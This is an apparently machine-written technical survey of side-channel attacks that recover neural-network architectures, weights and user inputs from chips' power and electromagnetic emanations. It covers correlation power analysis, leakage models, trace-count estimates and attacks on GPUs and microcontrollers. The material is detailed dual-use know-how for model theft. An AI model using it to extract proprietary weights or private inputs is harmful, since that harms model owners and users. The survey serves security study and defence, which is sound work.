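# Recovering the parameters of convolutional neural networks from electromagnetic and power emanations, and what this means for language models

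## What is being recovered, and what the attacker is assumed to know

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mainly on numbers learned in training, called its parameters. Producing them takes data, computing time and skilled labour, and many companies treat them as trade secrets. A chip that runs the network draws power and gives off an electromagnetic field, and both vary slightly with the numbers the chip is processing. These unintended signals are called emanations, and a recording of them, usually over one run of the network, is called a trace. Side-channel analysis infers from traces the data that the chip processed. Engineers have long used it against encryption hardware, and Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, date its use against neural networks to 2018. The targets since then include microcontrollers (small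 single-chip computers), FPGAs (chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture) and GPUs (processors built for many calculations in parallel). Most of the networks attacked have been convolutional, a kind used chiefly for images.

### One kernel, step by step

A convolutional layer holds a set of kernels, small blocks of weights that slide across the layer's input. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, illustrate the operation with a 7×7 image and a single 3×3 kernel. The kernel has nine weights. In the top left corner of the image it covers nine pixels, and the chip multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the nine products. It then adds a bias, a tenth learned number that shifts the result up or down, and applies an activation function $f$, a fixed non-linear rule:

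$$\text{output} = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_9x_9 + b)$$

The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative results with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is one number. The kernel then moves one pixel to the right, and the chip repeats the calculation with the same weights and different pixels. A 3×3 kernel fits into a 7×7 image in five positions across and five down, so the output is a 5×5 grid, which the next layer takes as its input. For a colour image, the kernel needs a 3×3 block of weights for each of the three colour channels, or 27 weights in total. A layer usually has dozens or hundreds of kernels.

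For side-channel analysis the interesting part is how the chip arrives at the sum. Most processors build it up over several steps, and each step leaves a running total, or partial sum:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i, \qquad z_0 = 0$$

Suppose the first three weights are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3 and the pixels under them are 2, 1 and 4. The partial sums are then 1.0, −0.2 and 1.0. The first depends on one unknown weight and each later one adds one more, so someone who knows the pixels can work out the weights one at a time. With 8-bit weights, this takes 256 guesses for each of nine weights, or 2,304 in all, compared with $256^9$ (about $5 \times 10^{21}$) combinations for guessing the whole kernel at once. The attack on GPUs in *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) relies on this property.

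The kernel also uses the same nine weights at all 25 positions. A dense layer, which has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, would need 1,225 weights to connect the same 49 pixels to 25 outputs. The attacker therefore has few unknowns to recover per kernel, and a single run of the network multiplies each weight by 25 different pixels. Parallel hardware reduces this advantage because it processes several kernels or positions at once, so their emanations overlap. Even the smallest version of NVDLA, the Nvidia accelerator that Gupta and his co-authors studied, can process eight kernels simultaneously.

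The format in which the chip stores a weight also matters, because it determines how many values an attacker has to consider and which bits change inside the chip. 32-bit floating point holds a number as a sign, eight bits of exponent (the power of two that sets the scale) and 23 bits of fraction. 16-bit floating point, or FP16, has five bits of exponent and ten of fraction. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the closest FP16 value to 0.1 is 0.0999755859375. Bfloat16 is also 16 bits long but keeps the eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format, which leaves seven for the fraction, so it covers the same range in coarser steps. 8-bit integer, or INT8, has only 256 possible values, and a separate scale factor converts them to the range the layer needs. Binary networks allow each weight only two values, +1 or −1, which reduces a multiplication to a one-bit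 logic operation.

### Why emanations depend on data

A digital chip represents bits as voltages on wires and transistors. When a bit changes, current flows to charge or discharge them, but very little flows while the bit keeps its value. In *I Know What You See*, Wei, Luo and colleagues (2018) divide a chip's power draw into a small static part, which comes from leakage current, and a dynamic part, which comes from transistors changing state and usually dominates. The dynamic part depends on the data. They measured the power draw by placing a one-ohm resistor in the supply line and recording the voltage across it with an oscilloscope. Changing currents also produce a changing electromagnetic field, which a small probe over the chip can pick up without altering the circuit.

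Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, trace the exploitation of electromagnetic emanations to the Second World War. They credit Wim van Eck with the first published demonstration on commercially available equipment. In 1985 he reconstructed the picture on a video display from its radiation. The methods now used against neural networks come from attacks on cryptographic keys in the 1990s. Paul Kocher showed in 1996 that the time a device takes to encrypt can reveal its key, and in 1999 he and two colleagues showed that its power consumption can too. The usual targets were smart cards, which keep a secret key in hardware that the attacker can physically hold.

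Kocher and his colleagues described two techniques in 1999 that research on neural networks still uses. In simple power analysis, the attacker identifies the sequence of operations from one trace or a few, often by eye. In differential power analysis, the attacker analyzes many traces statistically to detect effects too small to see in any one of them. Correlation analysis is a refinement of differential power analysis and the standard tool for recovering weights. It ranks candidate values by how well the leakage they predict matches the traces.

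A network's parameters are a much larger target than a cipher key. A key for the common cipher AES can be as short as 16 bytes, whereas the 15 image networks that Horváth and his co-authors studied have between 2.5 and 43.3 million parameters each.

### Architecture, parameters, inputs, or a copy

"Stealing a model" can mean several different things. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of the field, covers power and electromagnetic attacks on a network's architecture, its trained parameters and the private data that users feed into it. An attacker can also train a copy on the network's answers, which requires no measurement of the hardware.

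The architecture is the number, type, size and order of the layers, without the learned parameters. Gupta and colleagues recovered it from NVDLA running on an FPGA board. They trained classifiers on power traces and the timing of operations. The classifiers identified the number of layers, the kernel sizes and other settings of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the architecture would still have to train the network on his own data to get it working.

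Recovering the parameters as well as the architecture gives the attacker more than the architecture alone, because the two together are the complete model and no training is needed. BarraCUDA, for example, extracted weights and biases from convolutional layers on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers with a built-in GPU. "Extraction" can mean recovering anything from a handful of weights to a whole network, and these are very different results.

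Recovering the inputs is an attack on the user and may not harm the model's owner. The input could be a medical scan or, for a language model, a private message. Wei and his co-authors gave an early demonstration on images. They attacked an FPGA running a binary convolutional network that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28×28 images. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's structure and the image size but not the weights. In each clock cycle, the circuit takes in one pixel and computes one complete 3×3 window, so the power it draws in that cycle depends on a small patch of the image.

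Wei and colleagues' simpler method needs only a single trace. Where neighbouring pixels are alike, the circuit draws little power because almost nothing in it changes from one cycle to the next. Marking these low-power cycles as background leaves a silhouette of the digit. They tested the recovered pictures on a separate digit classifier that scores 99.2% on ordinary MNIST images. The classifier recognised 81.6% of the pictures correctly when the target network used 3×3 kernels and 64.6% when it used 5×5 kernels, whose larger window blurs the outline.

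The stronger method assumes the attacker can run their own images on the accelerator beforehand. Wei et al. recorded the power for 300 known images under nine of the layer's 64 kernels, and stored each patch of pixels with its nine readings. Each reading depends on twelve pixels, which have $256^{12}$ (roughly $8 \times 10^{28}$) possible combinations, too many to try. Looking up similar readings in the stored table gives a manageable list of candidates. Because the windows overlap, the candidates chosen for neighbouring windows must match on the pixels they share. With this check, the classifier recognised 89.8% of 200 new images, compared with 15% when the researchers averaged the candidates instead.

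These results are good, but the images were easy. MNIST digits are nearly black and white on a clean background, and the images used for preparation came from the same collection as the images under attack. The attack also recovered the outline of the breast and some of the shading from a mammogram. According to the paper, the method relies on a circuit design common in FPGAs and custom chips and does not carry over directly to GPUs.

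An attacker can also send many queries to the victim network, collect the outputs and train a new network to reproduce them. *CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) mentions Knockoff Nets as an example. The copy may behave much like the original while having entirely different weights, and perhaps a different architecture. This approach needs access to the network's outputs and a lot of computation, so the defences against it, such as query limits, have little to do with shielding a chip.

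### What weight recovery takes for granted

The rest of the argument concerns parameters, and nearly every study that recovers them makes similar assumptions. BarraCUDA's threat model is typical. The attacker has unrestricted physical access, so he can open the device and put a probe wherever the chip leaks most. He can record the emanations over many runs on different inputs. He also knows the network's architecture and has a second device with identical hardware on which to prepare.

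A partial sum contains products of weights and inputs, so the attacker has to know the input that a guessed weight multiplies to predict that weight's effect on the trace. Wei's attack solves the reverse problem, recovering unknown pixels while the weights stay fixed. In some cases the attacker only needs to know the inputs, while in others he has to choose them. Horvath and colleagues needed only known inputs for FP16 weights on one Jetson board, but on another, with INT8 weights, they chose the inputs to keep the search small. The first layer's input is the image, while each later layer's input is the output of the layer before it, which the attacker can calculate only if he has already recovered that earlier layer's weights.

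The attacker uses the second device for practice. He can load weights of his own choosing onto it and find out where on the chip and when during the run a given weight shows up in the measurements. This is called profiling. It also includes learning the order in which the compiled software adds up the products, which a list of layers does not provide. Horvath and his co-authors had to reverse-engineer the code that Nvidia's TensorRT generated before they knew which partial sums to look for. For this kind of attack, the attacker therefore needs to know both the network's architecture and how the compiled software carries out the computation.

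Two further assumptions, often unstated, are that the chip processes the data unencrypted and that it has no protection against side-channel analysis. In 2021, Méndez Real and Salvador knew of no attack on a protected neural network.

Smart cameras, vehicles and drones are the standard examples of real systems that fit these assumptions, and they mostly do. They run the network on board to save time or to avoid sending private data elsewhere. The software may offer no way to read out the weights, but, as Qaiss and colleagues observe, people whom the model's owner has no reason to trust physically control the hardware. A competitor can buy two drones, open one and practise on the processor of the other. But an attacker who holds a picture in front of a camera does not know the exact pixel values that reach the first layer, because the lens, the sensor and any preprocessing alter the image.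 He would probably have to find a way to feed images in digitally.

A customer who queries a network in a data centre chooses the inputs and may well know the architecture, but cannot get near the chip. The attack requires physical access, so this rules it out for everyone except an insider, even where the mathematics would allow it. Wei and his co-authors assume such an insider, who works for the company that hosts the network or the one that designed the accelerator, and who can attach measuring equipment or hide it in the hardware.

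### How secret is an architecture?

The assumption that the attacker knows the architecture is among the easier ones to defend. Many products use a published architecture, such as VGG or ResNet, because designing a new one is expensive and the published ones work. Several studies have also shown that emanations from a GPU can reveal a secret architecture.

Horváth and colleagues, who also wrote BarraCUDA, tested the easy version of the problem, identifying a known architecture, on a Jetson Nano. They took 15 well-known convolutional networks, including several sizes of EfficientNet, MobileNet and DenseNet, and made eight versions of each with different random weights. They trained a classifier to identify the architecture from electromagnetic traces of five of the versions and tested it on the other three. Given a single trace, it was right 99% of the time. One can almost identify the networks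 without a classifier, because each family has a recognisable pattern and the larger networks within a family take longer to run.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The attacker knows that the network is one of the 15, and the method cannot identify a network outside that list unless the attacker extends the profiling. The researchers prepared and carried out the attack on the same board, slowed the GPU to 76 MHz (its maximum is 920 MHz) and had the board signal the start of each run. Changing all the weights of a network barely changed the overall trace, so the classifier could ignore them, but recovering them takes statistics over many traces.

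Other studies don't require the list of candidates. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, 2021) describes reconstructing a network's layers and their settings from a single query, using a three-dollar magnetic sensor clipped to a GPU's power cable. The attacker needed to know only the query's dimensions, not its content. The tests included both familiar and randomly generated network designs.

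Liang and colleagues then used an antenna to record emanations from a desktop graphics card, an Nvidia RTX 2080, at a distance of two metres and also through a 16 cm drywall. The card's memory clock radiates at about 1,700 MHz, and the strength of that signal varies as the GPU reads and writes memory. In traces of VGG16 and ResNet18, convolutional layers begin with strong oscillations, follow an arc and end with a gap, so the researchers could identify them by eye. The duration of each layer indicated its settings. In one series with 3×3 kernels, a layer with 32 kernels lasted about 14,200 samples, one with 64 about 27,500 and one with 128 about 52,800. Some combinations of settings take nearly the same time, so the attacker has to compare several runs to tell them apart.

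The paper describes this work as preliminary. Brief operations such as pooling and ReLU were hard to tell apart, and with images as small as 28×28 the layers could not be distinguished at all. The paper also states that the method cannot recover parameters. An antenna two metres away picks up the timing of memory traffic, which depends on how much data the GPU moves and hardly at all on the values of that data.

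*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) automated the long-range attack with a system called ModelSpy. The attacker doesn't need to know the type of network, the size of its input or the number of inputs in a batch. ModelSpy handles convolutional layers and also transformer layers, the building blocks of language models. On five high-end consumer GPUs it identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and their settings with 94.0%, and it worked from up to six metres away.

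Those figures are high enough to build a useful imitation of the victim, which is what Xiao and his co-authors wanted. Recovering weights requires greater accuracy, since an attacker with the wrong kernel size will look for partial sums that the chip never computes. If errors were independent, an attacker with 94.0% accuracy per setting would get all 20 settings of a network right only about 29% of the time. An attacker could probably do better than that, because the sizes of adjoining layers have to match, which would expose many mistakes. It therefore seems fair to assume that the attacker knows the architecture of an ordinary convolutional network on a GPU, either from a published design or from a measurement followed by some checking.

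## How a weight is inferred from a trace

Once the architecture is known, the attacker recovers a weight by testing each possible value against the traces. For each value, the attacker calculates the number the chip would have computed and how strongly it would show in the trace, then compares this prediction with the measurement. The value whose predictions fit best over many runs is probably the weight.

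### From a number to a signal

The attacker needs a leakage model, a rule that turns a number inside the chip into an expected signal strength. The Hamming-weight model counts the 1 bits in a value. In binary, 9 is 1001 and 15 is 1111, so 15 should add twice as much to the signal as 9. The Hamming-distance model counts the bits that flip when one value replaces another, and a partial sum that goes from 9 to 15 flips two. For the partial sum $z_i = z_{i-1} + w_i x_i$, the two predictions are

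$$\mathrm{HW}(z_i) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{HW}(z_{i-1} \oplus z_i)$$

where $\oplus$ compares two values bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

The choice between the Hamming weight and the Hamming distance depends on what the hardware held before the new value arrived. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) describe a microcontroller whose data bus, the set of wires that carries data to and from memory, returns to all zeros before every instruction. Only the wires that carry a 1 then change, so the Hamming weight fits. A register, a small store for intermediate results, keeps its old value until a new one overwrites it, so the Hamming distance fits better. Batina and her co-authors therefore associate the Hamming weight with microcontrollers and the Hamming distance with FPGAs, custom chips and GPUs. *Power Side-Channel Attacks in Negative Capacitance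 Transistor (NCFET)* (2020) points out that registers account for a large part of a chip's data-dependent power.

Horvath and colleagues found that the Hamming weight and Hamming distance models both worked on their Jetson GPUs, where a value may travel over a bus and also overwrite a register. The two models give the same result for the first weight of a kernel if the sum starts at zero, because the bits that flip are then exactly the 1 bits of the new value. A poor model still works if it captures some of the signal, but the attacker needs more traces. *Profiling DPA* treats the number of traces needed as the main measure of a model's worth.

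### Predict, correlate, rank, repeat

Éric Brier, Christophe Clavier and Francis Olivier introduced correlation analysis in 2004. According to *Power Side Channels in Security ICs* (2016), they were the first to use the correlation coefficient explicitly to decide between guesses at a key. Suppose the attacker has $N$ traces. For one candidate weight he has $N$ predictions $h_1, \dots, h_N$, and at one moment in the run he has $N$ measurements $t_1, \dots, t_N$. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely the two rise and fall together:

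$$r = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{N} (h_d - \bar h)(t_d - \bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{N} (h_d - \bar h)^2 \; \sum_{d=1}^{N} (t_d - \bar t)^2}}$$

Here $\bar h$ and $\bar t$ are the averages. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Subtracting the averages removes any constant background, and the division removes the units, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts one bit adds. However, the attacker cannot distinguish two candidates whose predictions differ only by a constant.

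For a network, the attacker starts with a list of candidate values for a weight. FP16 has 65,536 bit patterns, but Horvath et al. considered only the 35,330 between −5 and 5, where most weights of trained convolutional networks lie. For each candidate and each trace, the attacker multiplies the candidate by the known input, adds the previous partial sum, rounds as the chip would and applies the leakage model. He then correlates each candidate's predictions with the measurements taken when the resulting sum leaks, and takes the highest-ranked candidate as the weight. He uses that weight to calculate the new partial sum for every trace, then recovers the next weight from the same recordings.

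The attack requires a prediction for every candidate value on every trace, so the number of predictions can be very large. *Power Analysis Part V*, a university lecture (Mooney, 2025), gives the example of an attack on one byte of a cipher key, where 1,000 traces and 256 candidates require 256,000 predictions. An FP16 weight on the Jetson Nano, with 35,330 candidates and up to 20 million traces, requires up to about 700 billion.

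Each partial sum adds only one unknown weight, so the attacker never has to guess a whole kernel at once. Attacks on ciphers divide the search in a similar way. *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key* treats the AES key as 16 independent bytes, so an attacker needs 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$). An attacker can recover those bytes in any order, but has to recover the weights in the order in which the chip adds their products. Choosing the wrong value for one weight can mislead the search for the weights that follow.

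The search is also harder to divide when the hardware adds several products before it stores a result. On the Jetson Orin Nano, one instruction adds four INT8 products, so the stored sum can depend on four weights, which have $2^{32}$, or 4.3 billion, combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero reduces the search to 256 candidates. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can instead hold the other inputs constant when they cannot be zero. Their products then add up to the same unknown number in every run, and the attacker guesses that number together with the one weight whose input varies. This adds at most 32 bits to the search, however many weights the sum contains.

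A single 32-bit weight has 4.3 billion possible values. Batina and colleagues attacked individual products on an 8-bit microcontroller, which has to store a 32-bit result as four separate bytes. They tested candidate weights in steps of 0.01, recovering the fraction byte by byte and the sign and exponent separately.

### A worked example

Suppose a weight is 3 and the attacker, who doesn't know this, records five runs with the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 9, 15 and 21. If there is no noise and the Hamming-weight model holds exactly, he measures 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3. These are the predictions for seven candidates:

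| Candidate | Products | Predicted Hamming weights | Correlation with 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4, 8, 12, 20, 28 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7, 14, 21, 35, 49 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

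For candidate 1, the predictions average 1.8 and the measurements average 2.6. The sum of products in the numerator is 1.6, and the two sums of squares are 2.8 and 3.2. The correlation is therefore $1.6 / \sqrt{2.8 \times 3.2}$, or about 0.53. Candidate 7 predicts the same value every time, so the formula divides by zero.

Candidates 3 and 6 both fit perfectly, because doubling a binary number moves its bits one place to the left and puts a zero at the end, which leaves the number of 1s unchanged. Candidates 1, 2 and 4 are indistinguishable from each other for the same reason. More traces with positive whole-number inputs would not separate the candidates within either group.

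Knowing the previous sum usually lets the attacker distinguish weights whose binary forms differ only by a left shift, such as 3 and 6. Suppose an earlier weight has brought the sum to 1, the next weight is 3, and the inputs are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The chip computes 4, 7, 10, 16 and 22, and the attacker measures the number of 1 bits in each, which is 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3. Candidate 3 still fits perfectly, but candidate 6 would give 3, 3, 3, 5 and 4, and its correlation drops to −0.28. Candidates 1 and 2 can also be told apart, because candidate 1 would give 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, while candidate 2 would give 2, 2, 3, 3 and 4. The shift is now detectable because adding 1 to a product changes its bits differently depending on their positions.

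Candidates 2 and 4 remain tied, because adding 1 to a multiple of two or four only sets its last bit. In a real attack, the previous sum varies from run to run, which breaks such ties. Candidate 7 now reaches a correlation of 0.88, though it is unrelated to the true weight. With five measurements, a correlation that high easily arises by chance.

### Scale and sign

The first weight of a kernel has no previous sum to compare it with, so its scale is the hardest to determine. This is also a problem with floating-point numbers, because doubling one raises its exponent by one and leaves the fraction unchanged, which can have little or no effect on the number of 1 bits. An exponent stored as 01100 becomes 01101, which has one more 1 bit, and 01101 becomes 01110, which has the same number. Qaiss and colleagues compared the correct first weight with the strongest competing candidate among those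 that differed from it only in the exponent. In four layers of a trained network, the Hamming weights of the products differed by 0 or 1 in at least 98% of cases, and in one of those layers they differed by exactly 1 in 92%.

The correlation subtracts the averages, so a difference that is always 1 has no effect on it. In simulations without noise, the remaining cases were enough to identify the right exponent, but Qaiss and his co-authors expect this to be extremely hard with noisy traces.

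In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues recommend guessing a kernel's first two weights together and using both partial sums, which gives 65,536 possible pairs for INT8 weights. This method determines the ratio between the two weights but not necessarily their scale. If every weight in a kernel doubles, so does every partial sum, and the predictions stay the same as long as the sums are positive whole numbers. The limited range of INT8 rules out many of these doubled kernels, because any weight above 63 no longer fits when doubled. Using both positive and negative inputs also helps, because a negative number in the usual integer format loses a 1 bit when it doubles.

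When none of the inputs is negative, the sign of a floating-point weight is ambiguous too. All the products of the first weight then have the same sign bit, so reversing the weight's sign changes the Hamming weight of every non-zero product by the same 1, which does not affect the correlation. A mistake here can reverse the signs of the whole kernel. If the first partial sum has the wrong sign, the later weights also fit with reversed signs, because flipping the sign bits of both the old and new sums leaves the Hamming distance between them unchanged.

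Inputs of zero barely help to distinguish a weight from its negative in practice, although in principle they break the tie because the product is zero for either sign. With thousands of zeros added, Qaiss and his co-authors still found a correlation above 0.998 between the predictions for a weight and for its negative. Integers are less prone to this ambiguity because their format doesn't store sign and magnitude separately. In the worked example with no previous sum, the predictions for candidate −3 with 8-bit products are 7, 6, 7, 5 and 6, and their correlation is −0.87, which is easy to distinguish from 1.

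Non-negative inputs are common because of ReLU. Whether they reach the next layer depends on where the network applies batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a layer's values. In the small network that Qaiss and colleagues mainly studied, batch normalisation comes after ReLU and restores negative values, so only the last layer has the problem. In VGG-11 and ResNet-18, it comes before ReLU, so the problem affects all the deeper layers.

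The attacker can often correct wrong signs afterwards. Each kernel in the last layer of the small network scores one class of image, so if the copy consistently misclassifies one class, he can flip that kernel's sign and test again with a few labelled images. In earlier layers, a kernel with the wrong sign gives the next layer wrong inputs, so he can detect the error from a noticeable drop in the correlations for the weights that use those inputs.

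### How noise sets the number of traces

In a real trace, the measuring equipment and the rest of the chip add noise that can be far stronger than the effect of one partial sum. This noise shrinks all the correlations by the same factor. If the right candidate's correlation falls from 1 to a small value $\rho$, that of candidate 1 in the example falls from 0.53 to 0.53$\rho$. With $N$ traces, the correlations also fluctuate by chance by roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is large when $N$ is small. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) reports an attack on an unprotected network using between 3 and 5,000 traces. With few traces, both right and wrong values had high correlations, which stabilized as the number of traces grew.

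A common rule of thumb for a small $\rho$ is

$$N \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2}$$

Distinguishing the right candidate for a weight from one unrelated wrong candidate takes about $28/\rho^2$ traces, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the leakage predicted for the right candidate and the measurements. With $N$ traces, the two candidates' correlations fluctuate around $\rho$ and 0 by about $1/\sqrt{N}$ each, so the gap between them fluctuates by about $\sqrt{2/N}$. For the right candidate to have the higher correlation 99.99% of the time, $\rho$ has to be 3.72 times this fluctuation, so $N = 2 \times 3.72^2 / \rho^2$, or $27.7/\rho^2$. A correlation of 0.1 requires about 2,800 traces, 0.01 about 280,000 and 0.001 about 28 million. Mangard, Oswald and Popp discuss such estimates in their 2007 textbook, *Power Analysis Attacks*.

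A simulation by Qaiss and colleagues allows a rough check of the rule against a real GPU. They added random noise to ideal traces until the simulated attack did about as well as BarraCUDA had on the Jetson Nano. The noise needed had a standard deviation of 850 bits. The Hamming weight of a random 16-bit number has a standard deviation of 2, so $\rho$ is about 2/850, or 0.0024, and the rule gives about 5 million traces. Some parameters on the actual board took up to 20 million, which is four times as many but the same order of magnitude.

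The rule is optimistic for weights. It considers a single rival, and with 35,330 candidates an average of three or four unrelated ones would still beat the right one. Reducing the chance that any of them wins to about 1% takes roughly $50/\rho^2$ traces. Many of the rivals are also similar to the right value. If the predictions for two candidates correlate at $\kappa$, the same derivation gives

$$N \approx \frac{28}{\rho^2 (1 - \kappa)}$$

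For candidate 1 in the example, where $\kappa$ is 0.53, the number of traces needed about doubles. For a weight and its negative, where $\kappa$ is 0.998, it increases 500-fold. At $\rho = 0.01$, the attacker would need 140 million traces to determine the sign this way, so correcting it afterwards is much more practical.

Some operations resist correlation analysis better than others. *An Operation-Based Metric for CPA Resistance*, by Pan, den Hartog and de Vink, found this for the operations that attacks on ciphers target. AES contains a substitution step that scrambles its input, so two keys that differ in one bit lead to very different predictions. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, fewer than ten noise-free traces were enough to recover the full AES key. By contrast, multiplying the same input by two neighbouring weights gives nearly the same product, and rounding can make the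 results identical.

A failed attack is hard to interpret. *The resistance of an FPGA implementation of Grasshopper block cipher* (2019) reports an attack on the cipher's last round that failed with 100,000 traces under both the Hamming-weight and the Hamming-distance model. By the rule of thumb, that many traces are enough only if $\rho$ is at least 0.017. The attack would have missed a weaker leak, or one that neither model describes well.

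Researchers usually measure progress by candidate rank, the position of the true weight in the ranking, with 0 for first place. A rank of 0 at one moment means little. In *Success through confidence*, an attack on AES ranked the correct value first after 280 observations but a wrong one first after 420. Tracking whether the rank stays at 0 as traces accumulate is therefore more informative.

An attacker doesn't know the true weight and so cannot calculate its rank, but he can look at the gap between the best candidate and the rest. Qaiss and his co-authors found that this gap was much smaller in layers where recovery failed. A rank above 0 doesn't always mean failure. Batina and colleagues recovered 0.890625 instead of 0.89, an error that would make a cipher key useless but hardly matters in most networks.

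### Detecting a leak and recovering a weight

Finding out that a weight affects the emanations takes far fewer traces than finding out its value. The standard test is TVLA, short for Test Vector Leakage Assessment. For BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues recorded one set of traces with a fixed weight and another in which that weight changed at random, while the inputs and all the other weights stayed the same. They then compared the two sets at every point in the trace with Welch's t-test:

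$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $m$ is the average of a set at that point, $s^2$ is its variance and $n$ is the number of traces. By convention, a $t$ above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a potential leak. On the Jetson Nano, a leak from the first weight was detected with 30,000 traces and a leak from a bias with 37,000. Recovering parameters took millions of traces.

The t-test only compares two averages, so it needs no leakage model or list of candidates. For the same reason, a study that reports only a positive t-test has detected a leak but has not identified any weights. The difference between the averages may take a form that neither leakage model captures, or be too weak to exploit with a realistic number of traces.

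This test requires changing the weights, which an attacker cannot do on the victim's device, so he runs it on his own during profiling. A trace of the first layer in BarraCUDA has 400,000 samples. Even without a leak, about seven samples in a million would pass the threshold by chance, or two or three false alarms per test. Horvath and his co-authors therefore checked the result for a few weights by correlating the traces with the known partial sums, which confirmed the leak each time.

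## Recovering weights from microcontrollers and CPUs

Microcontrollers are the easiest chips to attack in this way because they multiply one weight by one input and store the result before moving on to the next weight. The emanations at each step therefore depend on little other data. The chip also runs the same program for every input, so a given multiplication comes at roughly the same point in every trace.

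The resulting signal can be very strong. In *Guess My Weight* (2026), Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recorded the power draw of an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller running a small network. At the five moments they selected, the absolute correlation between the power draw and the Hamming weight of a single product was between 0.74 and 0.93. For the Jetson Nano GPU, the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues suggests a correlation of about 0.0024. Some of the difference is probably due to the Cortex-M4's software, which multiplied floating-point numbers through a long series of integer instructions, with the five moments spread over about 55 clock cycles.

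Multiplying in software also has a drawback for the attacker, because it takes longer for some numbers than for others. Later operations therefore occur at different times in different traces, and the attacker has to realign the traces before comparing them.

### Reading the structure from the trace

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues tried to recover complete networks from two microcontrollers. They developed the method on an ATmega328P, an 8-bit chip with a clean signal, and then moved to a noisier 32-bit Cortex-M3 running at 84 MHz. They opened the chip package and recorded the electromagnetic field with a near-field probe. Their attacker can feed in random inputs and see the outputs but, unlike most, must also work out the architecture.

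The activation function gives itself away by how long it takes. On the 8-bit chip, Batina and her co-authors timed four common functions on 2,000 random inputs each:

| Activation function | Shortest time (µs) | Longest time (µs) | Average time (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 222 | 189 |
| Tanh | 52 | 211 | 185 |
| Softmax | 724 | 877 | 814 |

ReLU only compares a number with zero, while the other three activation functions need exponentials and divisions. Sigmoid and tanh take about the same time on average, but their shortest times differ by a factor of three. The attacker can also tell the two apart by plotting the time against the input, because the pattern is more symmetric for tanh.

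Multiplications and activation functions look different in the trace, so the attacker can count a dense layer's neurons by eye. Each neuron produces one of the layer's outputs and has its own set of weights. In one layer, the trace showed 50 repetitions of 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, so the layer had 50 neurons with 20 inputs each.

The boundaries between layers were harder to see. To tell whether a neuron belonged to the current layer or the next one, Batina and colleagues attacked its weights twice, first assuming that it received the current layer's inputs and then that it received the outputs of the neurons already recovered. Under the wrong assumption, the predicted products are wrong and correlate less with the measurements.

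Reading the network's structure by eye works less well on faster chips. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2022), in *A Practical Introduction to Side-Channel Extraction of Deep Neural Network Parameters*, found it hardly feasible on a Cortex-M7, whose hardware multiplies floating-point numbers in a single clock cycle. They assumed instead that the attacker knows the architecture and has practised on an identical device to learn when each operation happens.

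### Weights from timing

Timing can also reveal the weights. *Leaky Nets* (Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, 2021) used timing and simple power analysis to recover the parameters and inputs of floating-point, fixed-point and binary networks. According to Joud et al., the attacks targeted three processors without floating-point hardware and relied mainly on the timing of ReLU and multiplication.

The time ReLU takes can depend on whether the neuron's sum is positive or negative. An attacker can use this by setting all but one of the neuron's inputs to zero and varying the remaining input $x$ until the timing changes. At that point $wx + b = 0$, which gives the ratio of the bias $b$ to the weight $w$. Maji and colleagues also wrote a ReLU that always takes the same time, which removes this signal. However, they showed on a single multiplication that correlation analysis can still work when the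 timing is constant.

The CPUs in ordinary computers can have the same weakness. Joud and colleagues describe an attack by Gongye et al. on an x86 processor. The processor needs extra clock cycles for extremely small floating-point numbers, known as subnormal numbers, and the attack used this delay to recover the weights and biases of a four-layer network precisely. Setting the processor to treat such numbers as zero would probably stop the attack.

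### Weights good enough for a working copy

Batina and colleagues used correlation analysis to recover the weights, aiming for a precision of about 0.01. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later summary of the work by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, reports that about 200 traces were enough to identify a weight. The example covers the first two of the weight's four bytes, which hold the sign, the exponent and the first seven bits of the fraction, as much information as a bfloat16 number contains. The Cortex-M3 required twice as many traces as the 8-bit chip, but collecting the extra traces took only about 20 seconds.

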